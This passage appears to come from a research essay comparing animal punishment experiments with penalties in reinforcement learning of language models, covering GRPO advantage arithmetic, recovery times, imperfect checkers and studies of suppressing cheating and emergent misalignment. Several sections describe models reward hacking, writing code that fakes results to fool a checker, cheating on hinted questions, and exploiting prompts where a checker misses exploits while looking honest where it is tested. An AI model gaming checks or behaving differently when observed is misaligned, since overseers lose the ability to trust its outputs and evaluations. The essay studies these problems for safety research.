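| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 | AMC, k = 1 | AMC, k = 256 |
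|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO and GRPO did. Rewarding only right answers gave similar accuracy but made the model's answers less varied, so it solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each.

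With 256 attempts, the penalized model only tied with the untrained one on MATH and AMC23, and its advantage on AIME 2025 was two problems out of thirty. The penalties mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Results from the second model, Qwen3-4B, also suggest this. It can answer in a "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length first, or in a non-thinking mode. Penalizing wrong answers in non-thinking mode brought its MATH accuracy there to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it scored in thinking mode.

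The formula shows how a penalty can make right answers more common. Suppose a model is choosing between three tokens, a wrong one with probability 0.6 and two others with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 (the numbers are invented). It picks the wrong one and gets an advantage of −1. With a learning rate of 1, the logit of the wrong token falls by 0.4, and the other two rise by 0.3 and 0.1, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Most of the probability the wrong token loses goes to the more likely alternative, which helps if that alternative is right but makes another mistake more common if it is wrong.

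### How long recovery takes

Now suppose that penalties have made one of two actions rare, and the rule then changes so that this action earns 1 and the other earns 0. This is like turning off the shock while the lever still delivers food. With the reward as the advantage and a learning rate of 1, the logit rises by 1 − p whenever the policy takes the suppressed action and otherwise stays the same. On average:

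**dθ/dt = p(1 − p)**

One unit of time is one sampled action. Solving the equation gives the time needed to return from p to 0.5:

**T = (1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 ln[(1 − p)/p]**

| Starting probability | Average samples before the action first appears | Time to return to 0.5 | Time if the trainer supplies the action each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 108 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,013 | 8 |

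From a probability of 0.001, recovery to 0.5 takes 1,013 units, and all but 13 of them pass before the probability reaches 0.1. The last column shows recovery when the trainer trains the policy on examples of the action instead of waiting for the policy to choose it. The logit then rises at the rate 1 − p, and recovery takes about 8 examples. Since the logit starts at the same value in both cases, the long wait comes from how rarely the policy samples the action, not from how far the penalties pushed the logit down.

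A policy can therefore appear to have lost a behavior that just hasn't been sampled. If the action's probability starts at 0.001, there is a 61 percent chance that 500 samples will not include it, in which case 500 rounds of training under the new rule will have changed nothing. Similarly, a rat that has stopped pressing doesn't experience what pressing would now bring.

Raising the temperature, a setting used when a model samples its outputs, makes unlikely choices more common. In the two-action policy, a temperature of 1.2 raises a probability of 0.001 to about 0.003, which roughly triples the chance of discovering that an action is now rewarded. Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) report in *T1* that training at temperatures of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. They suggest that once a model had begun to produce repetitive or meaningless text, it rarely sampled a coherent answer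 from which it could recover. The rare behavior in their case was the desirable one, but the difficulty is the same, because a model can't learn from the results of behavior it doesn't sample.

This policy also treats reward and penalty symmetrically. If the action earns −1 and its alternative earns 0, lowering the action's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 takes 1,013 units. Raising it back to 0.5 takes the same number. Here too, an action can recover fully when reward and penalty have symmetric effects.

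### Intensity

In the update formula, a penalty of −10 with a learning rate of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of −1 with a learning rate of 1. The closest counterpart to shock intensity is therefore the total downward push, which depends on the penalty's size, the learning rate and the number of updates. This is an analogy that the machine-learning studies did not set out to test.

Machine learning may have a counterpart to Miller's finding that a strong shock suppresses rats' behavior less if it builds up gradually. If an action earns a reward of 1 and a penalty of only 0.5, the net reward is still positive, and training continues to make the action more likely. By the time a stronger penalty is introduced, the policy takes the action almost every time, so each penalty changes it little.

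Many training methods do not use the raw score as the advantage, however. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

**Advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Suppose that two of eight outputs receive −1 and the other six receive 0. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each penalized output has an advantage of −1.73. Increasing the penalty to −10 makes the mean and standard deviation ten times as large too, so the advantage is still −1.73 and the added severity has no effect.

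Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, give the general result for answers graded only as right or wrong. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −√(r/(1 − r)), which depends only on r, the share of the group that is right. A single wrong answer in a group of eight gets −2.65, while seven wrong answers get −0.38 each, so mistakes receive a smaller penalty when they are common.

If all eight outputs receive the same penalty, every score equals the mean and the advantages are zero, so the penalty doesn't reduce a behavior that appears in every output. Zhu and colleagues had to turn off normalization because their wrong answers all scored −1 and would otherwise have produced no learning.

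The size of a penalty matters again when a group has more than two different scores, but its effect is not always the intended one. Suppose a group contains three right answers worth 1, three ordinary mistakes worth 0 and two outputs with a special penalty.

| Output | Advantage with a penalty of −1 | Advantage with a penalty of −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary mistake | −0.16 | 0.47 |
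| Penalized output | −1.44 | −1.72 |

The larger penalty adds little to the push against the penalized outputs. It mainly affects the ordinary mistakes, which now score above average, so training makes them more likely.

Some methods avoid this by not dividing by the standard deviation. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, that a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. Hou and colleagues also omit it and subtract the average score of the other answers from each answer's score. If two of eight answers are penalized under their method, each penalized answer gets an advantage of −0.86 with a penalty of −1 and −8.6 with a penalty of −10.

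Answers that were repetitive, garbled or too long scored −1, while ordinary answers scored 0 or 1. After 120 training steps, the model trained with this penalty exceeded the length limit in 1.6 percent of its answers and had an accuracy of 81.2 percent. Without the penalty, the figures were 16.3 percent and 76.4 percent. The penalty stayed in force throughout, so like Karsh's experiment with rats in an alley, this experiment shows suppression but does not test recovery.

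PPO and GRPO also limit how far a policy can move on one batch of outputs. Once the probability of a penalized token has fallen by a set fraction, typically a fifth, the penalty on that token has no further effect until the model produces new outputs. Lowering a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 by a fifth per batch would take about 28 batches, however large the penalty. These methods therefore make it hard for one severe penalty to suppress a behavior the way a single severe shock can stop a dog from eating.

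### Immediacy

A checker usually scores only the final answer, so the penalty for a mistake in the second line of a solution may come several thousand tokens later. A delay of several seconds weakens the effect of a shock on a rat, but the delay in training does not weaken the penalty, because the program has stored the whole answer and applies the penalty to every token in it. However, the correct steps receive the same penalty as the faulty one.

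Rewards from right answers can cancel these unfair penalties. Suppose that all eight answers in a GRPO group begin with the same correct step, and that six of them end up right. The step gains 0.58 from each of the six right answers and loses 1.73 from each of the two wrong ones, so the total is zero. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, then, scoring the whole answer mainly makes learning noisier. Training on wrong answers alone provides no rewards to offset the penalties, although a step the model is already nearly certain to write receives only a small update.

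Many versions of GRPO also divide by the length of the answer, so each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would in one of 200. Dr. GRPO removes this division as well.

In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried penalizing the correct steps in a wrong solution less than the incorrect ones. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each of 2,069 math problems, and nearly 15,000 of the solutions were wrong. A program split each wrong solution into steps. Two other models judged the steps, and the researchers counted a step as correct only if both models judged it correct. One version of the training penalized all parts of a wrong solution equally, and the other halved the penalty on the correct steps.

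Halving the penalty on the correct steps raised accuracy from 70.5 to 72.2 percent on the 2024 AIME problems and from 52.0 to 54.4 percent on the 2025 problems. On a set of 500 easier problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 94.0 to 93.4 percent. The average over four tests, including one of programming, rose by one point. Reducing the penalty helped up to a point, after which the benefit declined.

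That is modest support for precise penalties, which depend on knowing which steps are faulty. One judge approved 32 percent of the tokens in the wrong solutions, the other approved 55 percent, and they approved 22 percent when both had to agree. Even so, all three ways of marking the steps gave better results on the AIME problems than penalizing whole solutions.

Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, but did not test whether a mistake takes longer to return when only the faulty step is penalized. The animal experiments on delay also did not test whether behavior takes longer to return when punishment is immediate.

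### Consistency

A checker can penalize only the behavior it detects. Suppose a model can exploit a flaw in the checker, for instance by writing a program that passes the tests without doing its job. With invented numbers, the exploit earns 1 if the checker misses it and −1 if the checker catches it, while honest attempts earn 0.4 on average. If the checker catches a share c of the exploits, they earn an average of (1 − c) − c, or 1 − 2c, which is less than 0.4 only if c is above 0.3. With a penalty of −5, they earn an average of 1 − 6c, which is less than 0.4 if c is above 0.1.

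| Average score of honest attempts | Share the checker must catch, penalty −1 | Share the checker must catch, penalty −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 3% |

A larger penalty or a better alternative can thus make up for poor detection. This fits the finding that occasional shocks more easily stop rats from responding once food is withheld.

Group normalization also undermines this arithmetic. Take a group of eight with four exploits and four honest attempts, each honest attempt worth exactly 0.4. With a penalty of −5 and a 15 percent chance of catching each exploit, an exploit's average reward is only 0.1, so training should discourage it. But the checker misses all four exploits in about half of such groups, and each then has an advantage of +1. When it catches one, the large penalty also inflates the standard deviation, so the average advantage of the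 four exploits is only −0.24. Averaged over all such groups, the exploits' advantage is positive, and training reinforces them. Training discourages exploits in these groups only if the checker catches more than about 28 percent of them, compared with 10 percent without normalization. With a penalty of −1, the threshold is about 37 percent, so making the penalty five times as large helps much less than the table suggests.

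*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes how language models acting as judges give credit for wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers reject right ones, often because of their format. If such mistakes are random, Gupta and Joshi explain, the speed of learning is multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. In one comparison they cite, a judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, so the learning signal would be about half as strong as with a perfect checker. If the error rates add up to more than 1, training makes the model worse.

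Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the scores on 40 percent of questions and still got one Qwen model to 72.0 percent on a math test, compared with 75.9 percent when all the scores were correct. A Llama model, however, collapsed with 30 percent reversed.

Predictable checker errors do more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a checker they had deliberately corrupted. Random errors mainly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model added the word and still did the arithmetic, but its accuracy leveled off at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with an accurate checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model wrote code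 and made up the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent.

The drop in accuracy depended on how much the trigger word improved an answer's score and how often the model used the word before training. Prior use mattered because a policy can't learn to use an exploit it never tries. The same dependence on sampling slows recovery. When the corrupted checker rewarded a trigger only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

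A checker's misses can also depend on the prompt. Suppose that in the example above, the checker always catches the exploit on half the prompts and never on the other half. It catches 50 percent overall, well above the 30 percent needed. If the misses were random, the exploit would earn an average of 0 and disappear. But if the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, its best policy is to behave honestly on the first kind and exploit the second. This earns an average of 0.7, compared with 0.4 for behaving honestly on every prompt. The model then learns a conditional rule, much as some self-injuring children stopped hurting themselves only around the adults who had shocked them. Someone who tests the model only on the first kind of prompt will not see the exploit.

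Egashira and colleagues made most of their errors depend on the output, so they did not test this case directly. But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) investigates persistent errors in a real test suite for computer programs, where the false passes are specific to particular tasks.

Detection rates can also change as a model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that had no access to the right answers and rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. In the invented example, with a penalty of −1, a detection rate of 68 percent is more than enough to make an exploit not worth using, but 17 percent is too low. An exploit could therefore return during training with the penalty unchanged.

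### Alternatives and variety

Rats avoid a punished lever more reliably when another lever earns food. Penalizing a model's output always makes some alternative more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but that alternative may not be a good one. This may be why Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline noticeably after hundreds of updates that only penalized wrong answers. When they also rewarded right answers, at a tenth of the strength, performance did not decline, and first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose to 76.6 percent, equal to PPO's.

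In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the models had an obvious alternative to the penalized behavior. A corrupted checker rejected correct answers if they used a particular formatting symbol. The models stopped using the symbol, found other ways to write the answer and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker. Because they lost nothing by switching, nothing in training favored using the symbol again.

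Other methods build the alternative into the training data by pairing each rejected answer with a preferred one. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) found that using wrong answers with plausible reasoning as the rejected ones improved all three of their models beyond what earlier reinforcement learning had achieved. One model gained about two points on average. The other kinds of wrong answers they tried did not help consistently.

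Varying the prompts corresponds to punishing an animal in several settings. A simple model shows why doing so could help. Suppose the logit of an unwanted behavior is the sum of a part shared by all prompts and a part specific to each kind of prompt. The logit starts at 2, a probability of 0.88, and penalties lower it to −4, a probability of 0.018, on every kind of prompt used in training. Each penalty lowers the shared part and the part specific to the penalized kind of prompt by the same amount.

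| Kinds of prompt used in training | Probability on those prompts | Probability on a new kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

When training penalizes the behavior on only one kind of prompt, half of the change is specific to that kind, and the behavior returns in more than a quarter of outputs when the prompt changes, which looks like renewal. With twenty kinds, nearly all of the change is in the parameters that all prompts share. Actual networks do not separate shared and prompt-specific parameters this neatly, so experiments are needed to determine how far a penalty generalizes.

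### Where the comparison fails

A penalty is a number that the training program multiplies by a gradient, and the formula has no term for fear. Penalizing one behavior can affect others that nobody meant to penalize, as fear does in rats, but in a trained policy this happens because different behaviors share parameters.

The penalty also usually comes after the output is complete and isn't part of anything the model reads. So unlike a rat, a model gets no sign that the penalties have stopped, and its probabilities stay the same until something else changes the parameters. There is therefore no reason to expect the faster recovery that Azrin's pigeons showed after consistent punishment.

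Elapsed time does not change a stored model. If its parameters are fixed, the same prompt gives the same probabilities a year later, so there is no counterpart to the spontaneous recovery seen in rats after a week's break. A different prompt can still bring a behavior back at once without training, but recovery through learning requires further updates.

Those updates need not reward the behavior. Many training methods include a term that pulls the policy back toward an earlier version of the model, in which the penalized behavior may have been common. In the two-action policy, this pull is also proportional to p(1 − p), so it is weak when the behavior is rare. If an action's probability was originally 0.5 and has fallen to 0.01, a pull of the strength Zhu and colleagues used for PPO and GRPO would at first raise it about 200 times more slowly than a reward of 1 would.

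The two-action policy is too simple to distinguish unlearning a behavior from suppressing it, because it has only one number, which rewards raise and penalties lower. In a large network, training can make an output rare by altering the parameters that produce it, or by leaving those alone and making a small adjustment elsewhere that steers the model away from it. The update formula allows both, and the output could be equally rare either way.

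## Tests of whether penalized behavior returns in trained models

The closest equivalent to turning off the shock while the lever still delivers food would be to stop penalizing a behavior that the reward still favors and continue training the model. The nearest example comes from a study with a different purpose.

### Dropping a penalty while the reward stays

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counselor's replies to patients. A second model, trained to predict which replies clinical psychologists would prefer, scored each reply. When the counselor model was trained on these scores alone, it picked up habits that raised its score without helping the patient. By the end of training, about 60 percent of its replies began with "Okay".

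In another run, a language model looked for such habits every five training steps and wrote penalties for them. A reply lost 0.5 points for each listed habit it contained. When a habit stopped appearing in the sampled replies, the program removed the penalty for it. The scoring model stayed the same, so it presumably still gave higher scores to replies with the habit.

The most common habits never fully disappeared, and the program kept penalizing them. Several rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, and the program dropped their penalties. It should have penalized them again if they had become common again. Over 200 steps, it reintroduced none of the twenty penalties in the counseling run. In a similar run on short stories, it reintroduced one of fifteen, penalizing excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45.

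This is only weak evidence of lasting suppression. A habit that has become rare can be absent from a batch of 512 replies by chance, so the program could drop a penalty while the model still had the habit. Some habits may also have returned under new names. At step 25 the program penalized unrequested explanations of how an activity works, and it added penalties for much the same thing at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177. A proper test of recovery would drop all the penalties at once and continue training on the original scores.

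### Teaching a model to cheat again

Researchers have more often tested recovery by retraining a model on the unwanted behavior. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, first taught OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions. Most of the 2,000 training questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a professor had chosen it, and the training answers followed the hint. The researchers measured cheating as the share of questions that the model got right without a hint but answered with the hinted wrong option when given a hint. This share rose from 26.1 percent in the original model to 70.3 percent after the training.

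They then tried to suppress the cheating by training the model on 1,000 new questions that also contained hints. In supervised training, the model learned from correct worked answers. In GRPO, it wrote four answers to each question, and each answer scored +1 if it was correct, −1 if it matched the planted answer and −0.2 otherwise.

A third method, PEARL, extends GRPO. The researchers saved answers in which the model had cheated, made it continue from the opening of one, and scored only the continuation. They reasoned that a model that has nearly stopped cheating seldom begins a cheating answer, so ordinary training gives it little practice at abandoning one partway through.

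Finally, they retrained some copies of each model on cheating examples and others on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the hints.

| Method of suppression | Cheating after suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
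| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Five hundred cheating examples made little difference, but 2,000 brought back about half the cheating in models that had received supervised training or GRPO. PEARL was more durable, although in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, supervised training held up better after 2,000 examples.

The retraining examples teach cheating, so the return of cheating does not show that the old learning survived. A better test would train the suppressed model and a model that never learned to cheat on the same examples. If the suppressed model learned faster, that would show it had kept some of the old learning. He and colleagues report no such comparison for cheating. The original model reached 70.3 percent after three passes through 2,000 examples, of which 1,600 taught cheating and 400 were ordinary questions with honest answers, so its training differed from the retraining.

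### A comparison with a model that never learned the behavior

They do provide this comparison for a second behavior. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. He and colleagues reproduced this by training GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Another language model judged 29.5 percent of the trained model's answers to eight open-ended questions to be misaligned, compared with about 1.5 percent for the original model.

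No hint triggers this behavior, so the researchers suppressed it using 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers. Before applying GRPO or PEARL, they gave the model a short round of supervised training. Both methods used the judge's rating as the reward. The researchers then trained each suppressed model on insecure code again and gave the original model the same training.

| Training before the insecure code | Misaligned answers at the start | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
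|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Misaligned, then supervised training | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Misaligned, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Misaligned, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

All three suppressed models became misaligned more slowly than the model that had never been misaligned. After PEARL, misalignment hardly returned, even with three times as many examples as in the original set. On 48 other questions, the misalignment rate after PEARL rose from 1.6 to 2.0 percent. The judge that supplied the rewards also measured the results, so the models could have learned to score well with that particular judge. However, PEARL still had the lowest final rates when three other models did the judging.

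This slow relearning is the best evidence among these experiments of durable suppression in a language model. Rats show the opposite when they relearn a response faster than naive rats learn it. But slow relearning does not establish that the original learning is gone, because the safety training could protect any model against insecure code, even one that had never been misaligned.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers would need to give the original model the same PEARL training and then train it on the insecure code. If its rate of misaligned answers rose to only 0.5 percent, for example, the 1.7 percent in the previously misaligned model would suggest that some of the old learning had survived. If both models reached 1.7 percent, the comparison would give no evidence that any had survived.

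The retraining data also contain only code, with no harmful answers to open-ended questions. A model might quickly return to writing insecure code while its answers to other questions stayed harmless. In that case, PEARL would have broken the link between the two behaviors without making insecure code harder to relearn.

### How much of the durability comes from penalties

GRPO and PEARL both mix reward with penalty. Zhu and colleagues isolated the penalty by updating their models only on wrong answers, but they did not test whether those wrong answers returned.

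The nearest thing to a pure penalty in He and colleagues' study is gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to make given examples less likely. The researchers combined it with ordinary training on acceptable answers to keep the model working. It reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B only from 70.3 to 44.7 percent. In Qwen3-4B, cheating fell to 0.6 percent, but the model also got only 0.7 percent of the questions with hints right. Because it gave neither the right answer nor the planted one, the low cheating rate is little evidence of what it had learned, just as a rat's failure to press a lever while freezing is little evidence of what the rat has learned. When the researchers used gradient ascent against insecure code, misaligned answers fell to 4.3 percent and then rose to 14.1 percent after 18,000 examples, about the same as after supervised training.

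GRPO also failed to suppress cheating in Qwen3-4B without a round of supervised training first. Cheating rose from 71.9 to 74.8 percent, and accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8 to 25.1 percent. He and colleagues attribute this to the model sampling too few honest answers for the comparison within each group to be useful. Supervised training beforehand solved this, and cheating fell to 1.3 percent.

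In GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, GRPO worked well against misalignment without supervised training. With eight sampled answers per question, 0.25 percent of answers were misaligned after suppression. After training on 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate was 3.22 percent, compared with 6.3 percent when supervised training had come first. The good examples used in supervised training therefore can't be the only reason GRPO's effects lasted.

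PEARL's advantage probably does not come only from the half-finished bad answers. The researchers gave some models similar unfinished answers but trained them to continue with a fixed correction and a good answer, without scores. Misalignment in these models rose from 1.6 to 12.5 percent under retraining. Letting the model write its own continuations and scoring them evidently had a more lasting effect than showing it what to write. It is unknown whether this is because bad continuations lowered the probability of similar ones or because good continuations raised theirs. Training a version of PEARL only on continuations with below-average scores would help to answer this.

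### Unrelated training and new contexts

Cheating that returns without retraining is stronger evidence that some of the learned behavior survived suppression. In GPT-OSS-20B, cheating roughly doubled after training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, whichever method had suppressed it. But the original model followed hints on 26.1 percent of questions before it was trained to cheat, and none of the suppressed models rose above 12.4 percent. The increase may therefore have been a drift back toward the original model's behavior, unrelated to the later training to cheat.

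In the same test with Qwen3-4B, the model that was still cheating 74.8 percent of the time after GRPO cheated only 5.2 percent of the time after the reasoning examples. The examples alone were apparently enough to stop most of the cheating. The models that had already stopped cheating ended at between 4.0 and 4.5 percent, but we can learn little from these rates about how durable their suppression was, since the model that had kept cheating after GRPO ended at nearly the same rate.

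Misaligned answers did not return after unrelated training. Their rate fell further, from 3.6 to 0.9 percent, in the model where supervised training had suppressed them, and stayed near zero for PEARL.

Whether penalized behavior returns may depend more on a change of context than on further training, as it does for rats that resume pressing outside the box where they were punished. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that some common remedies for emergent misalignment removed it in standard tests but not in contexts resembling the original training. These remedies do not rely on penalties. He and colleagues tested misalignment with open-ended questions, so the low rates they found for PEARL do not rule out misalignment in contexts like those of its training. In 2025 Anthropic researchers likewise reported that a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning still misbehaved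 in some contexts after safety training, but that training was broader than a penalty on the cheating itself.

### Toxic text and the neurons behind it

Researchers can also examine a model's internals to see whether training removed the mechanism that produces an unwanted output. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) did this for toxic language in GPT-2, a small, early language model. The researchers trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

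GPT-2 contains many simple units called neurons. Each active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal calculations. Lee and colleagues had identified some vectors that push the model toward toxic words. After DPO, the model produced less toxic text because small changes throughout the network together steered it away from such output. The vectors themselves had not changed, and the model could still produce toxic text if something activated them.

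This looks like suppression without elimination, but the unchanged vectors are weaker evidence for that than they appear. Every set of parameters the researchers compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original (1 would mean that the two pointed in exactly the same direction). The parameters responsible for the drop in toxicity must therefore also have barely changed by this measure, so a small change in a parameter does not show that it had no part in the drop.

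*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) disputes the importance of the toxic neurons. The researchers isolated DPO's effect on these neurons with activation patching, which transfers the activity of chosen neurons from one version of a model to another. Patching the toxic neurons lowered toxicity by 2.5 to 24 percent, depending on the model, which was less than DPO achieved. The rest of the effect came from small shifts across many other neurons. The researchers sorted the contributing neurons into four groups, and patching all four reduced toxicity as much as DPO did, or more.

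They could also reduce toxicity more than DPO did by adjusting the neurons' activity directly, without changing any of the model's parameters. Toxic output can therefore fall sharply with the original parameters intact, as the earlier study suggested, even though the toxic neurons account for only part of DPO's effect.

Neither result shows what a penalty does by itself, because DPO always pairs the rejected text with a preferred one. Finding the old vectors also doesn't show how easily toxic output would return. Measuring that would require retraining the model and comparing it with one that had never learned toxic language. No version of GPT-2 can serve as that comparison, because GPT-2 learned to write toxic text in its original training.

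### The experiment that is missing

A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that varied the size, timing and detection rate of a penalty independently and then measured recovery. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) varied the weight of a penalty and the share of bad outputs it caught, but they report how the models behaved while the penalty was still in force. The experiments by He and colleagues did measure recovery, but they compared training methods, judges and the number of answers sampled rather than varying those three properties independently. Misalignment after 18,000 examples of insecure code was 1.5 percent when GRPO sampled 24 answers per question and 3.2 percent when it sampled eight.

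In a suitable experiment, researchers would first reward a small model for an easily recognized behavior, such as a particular way of cheating on programming tests. They would then train copies of this model with both the reward and a penalty for the behavior. They could use three sizes of penalty, three detection rates and two kinds of timing, with the penalty either applied only to the tokens that carry out the cheat or spread over the whole answer. That makes 18 conditions, or 54 models with three runs per condition. The training method must not divide scores by their standard deviation, because this can cancel the differences in penalty size.

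The researchers should stop the penalties when each model reaches the same probability of cheating, such as one in a thousand. In the two-action policy described earlier, recovery takes roughly ten times as long when the starting probability is ten times lower. If a severe penalty made cheating ten times rarer than a mild one did, its effect would therefore seem to last longer, even if severity made no other difference. The researchers could measure such low rates by calculating the probability that the model gives to a stored set of cheating answers, though the set might miss some new ways of cheating.

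They would then test separate copies of each model:

- With no further training, they would give one copy new kinds of prompts. Any return of cheating would have to come from what the model had already learned.
- They would train another copy with the reward still available and no penalty, letting it discover for itself that cheating paid.
- They would train a third copy on a few examples of cheating and count how many it needed. This avoids the long wait for a rare behavior to appear.
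- They would train a fourth copy on unrelated material.

These tests need at least three comparison models. One would never have learned to cheat but would go through the same training on honest answers and penalties. Since it would rarely cheat on its own, it would also be penalized on supplied examples of cheating. If the suppressed model relearned cheating faster than this model learned it, some of the old learning must have survived. If both learned at the same speed and cheating returned in none of the other tests, the case for elimination would be fairly strong. Another model would learn to cheat and then train only on honest answers, which would help to separate the effect of those answers from that of the penalties.

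The last comparison model would correspond to a yoked rat. It would learn to cheat and then receive the same penalties at the same times as its partner, but for randomly chosen answers. Church's objection to yoked animals applies less here because both models can start as identical copies, equally sensitive to penalties. They would still diverge during training, so each pair would need several runs.

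In the two-action policy, recovery depends only on the behavior's current probability. If large networks work the same way, all 18 conditions should recover at the same speed once their starting probabilities match. A consistent difference would mean that the way a penalty reduced cheating had a lasting effect beyond the change in the model's current probability of cheating.
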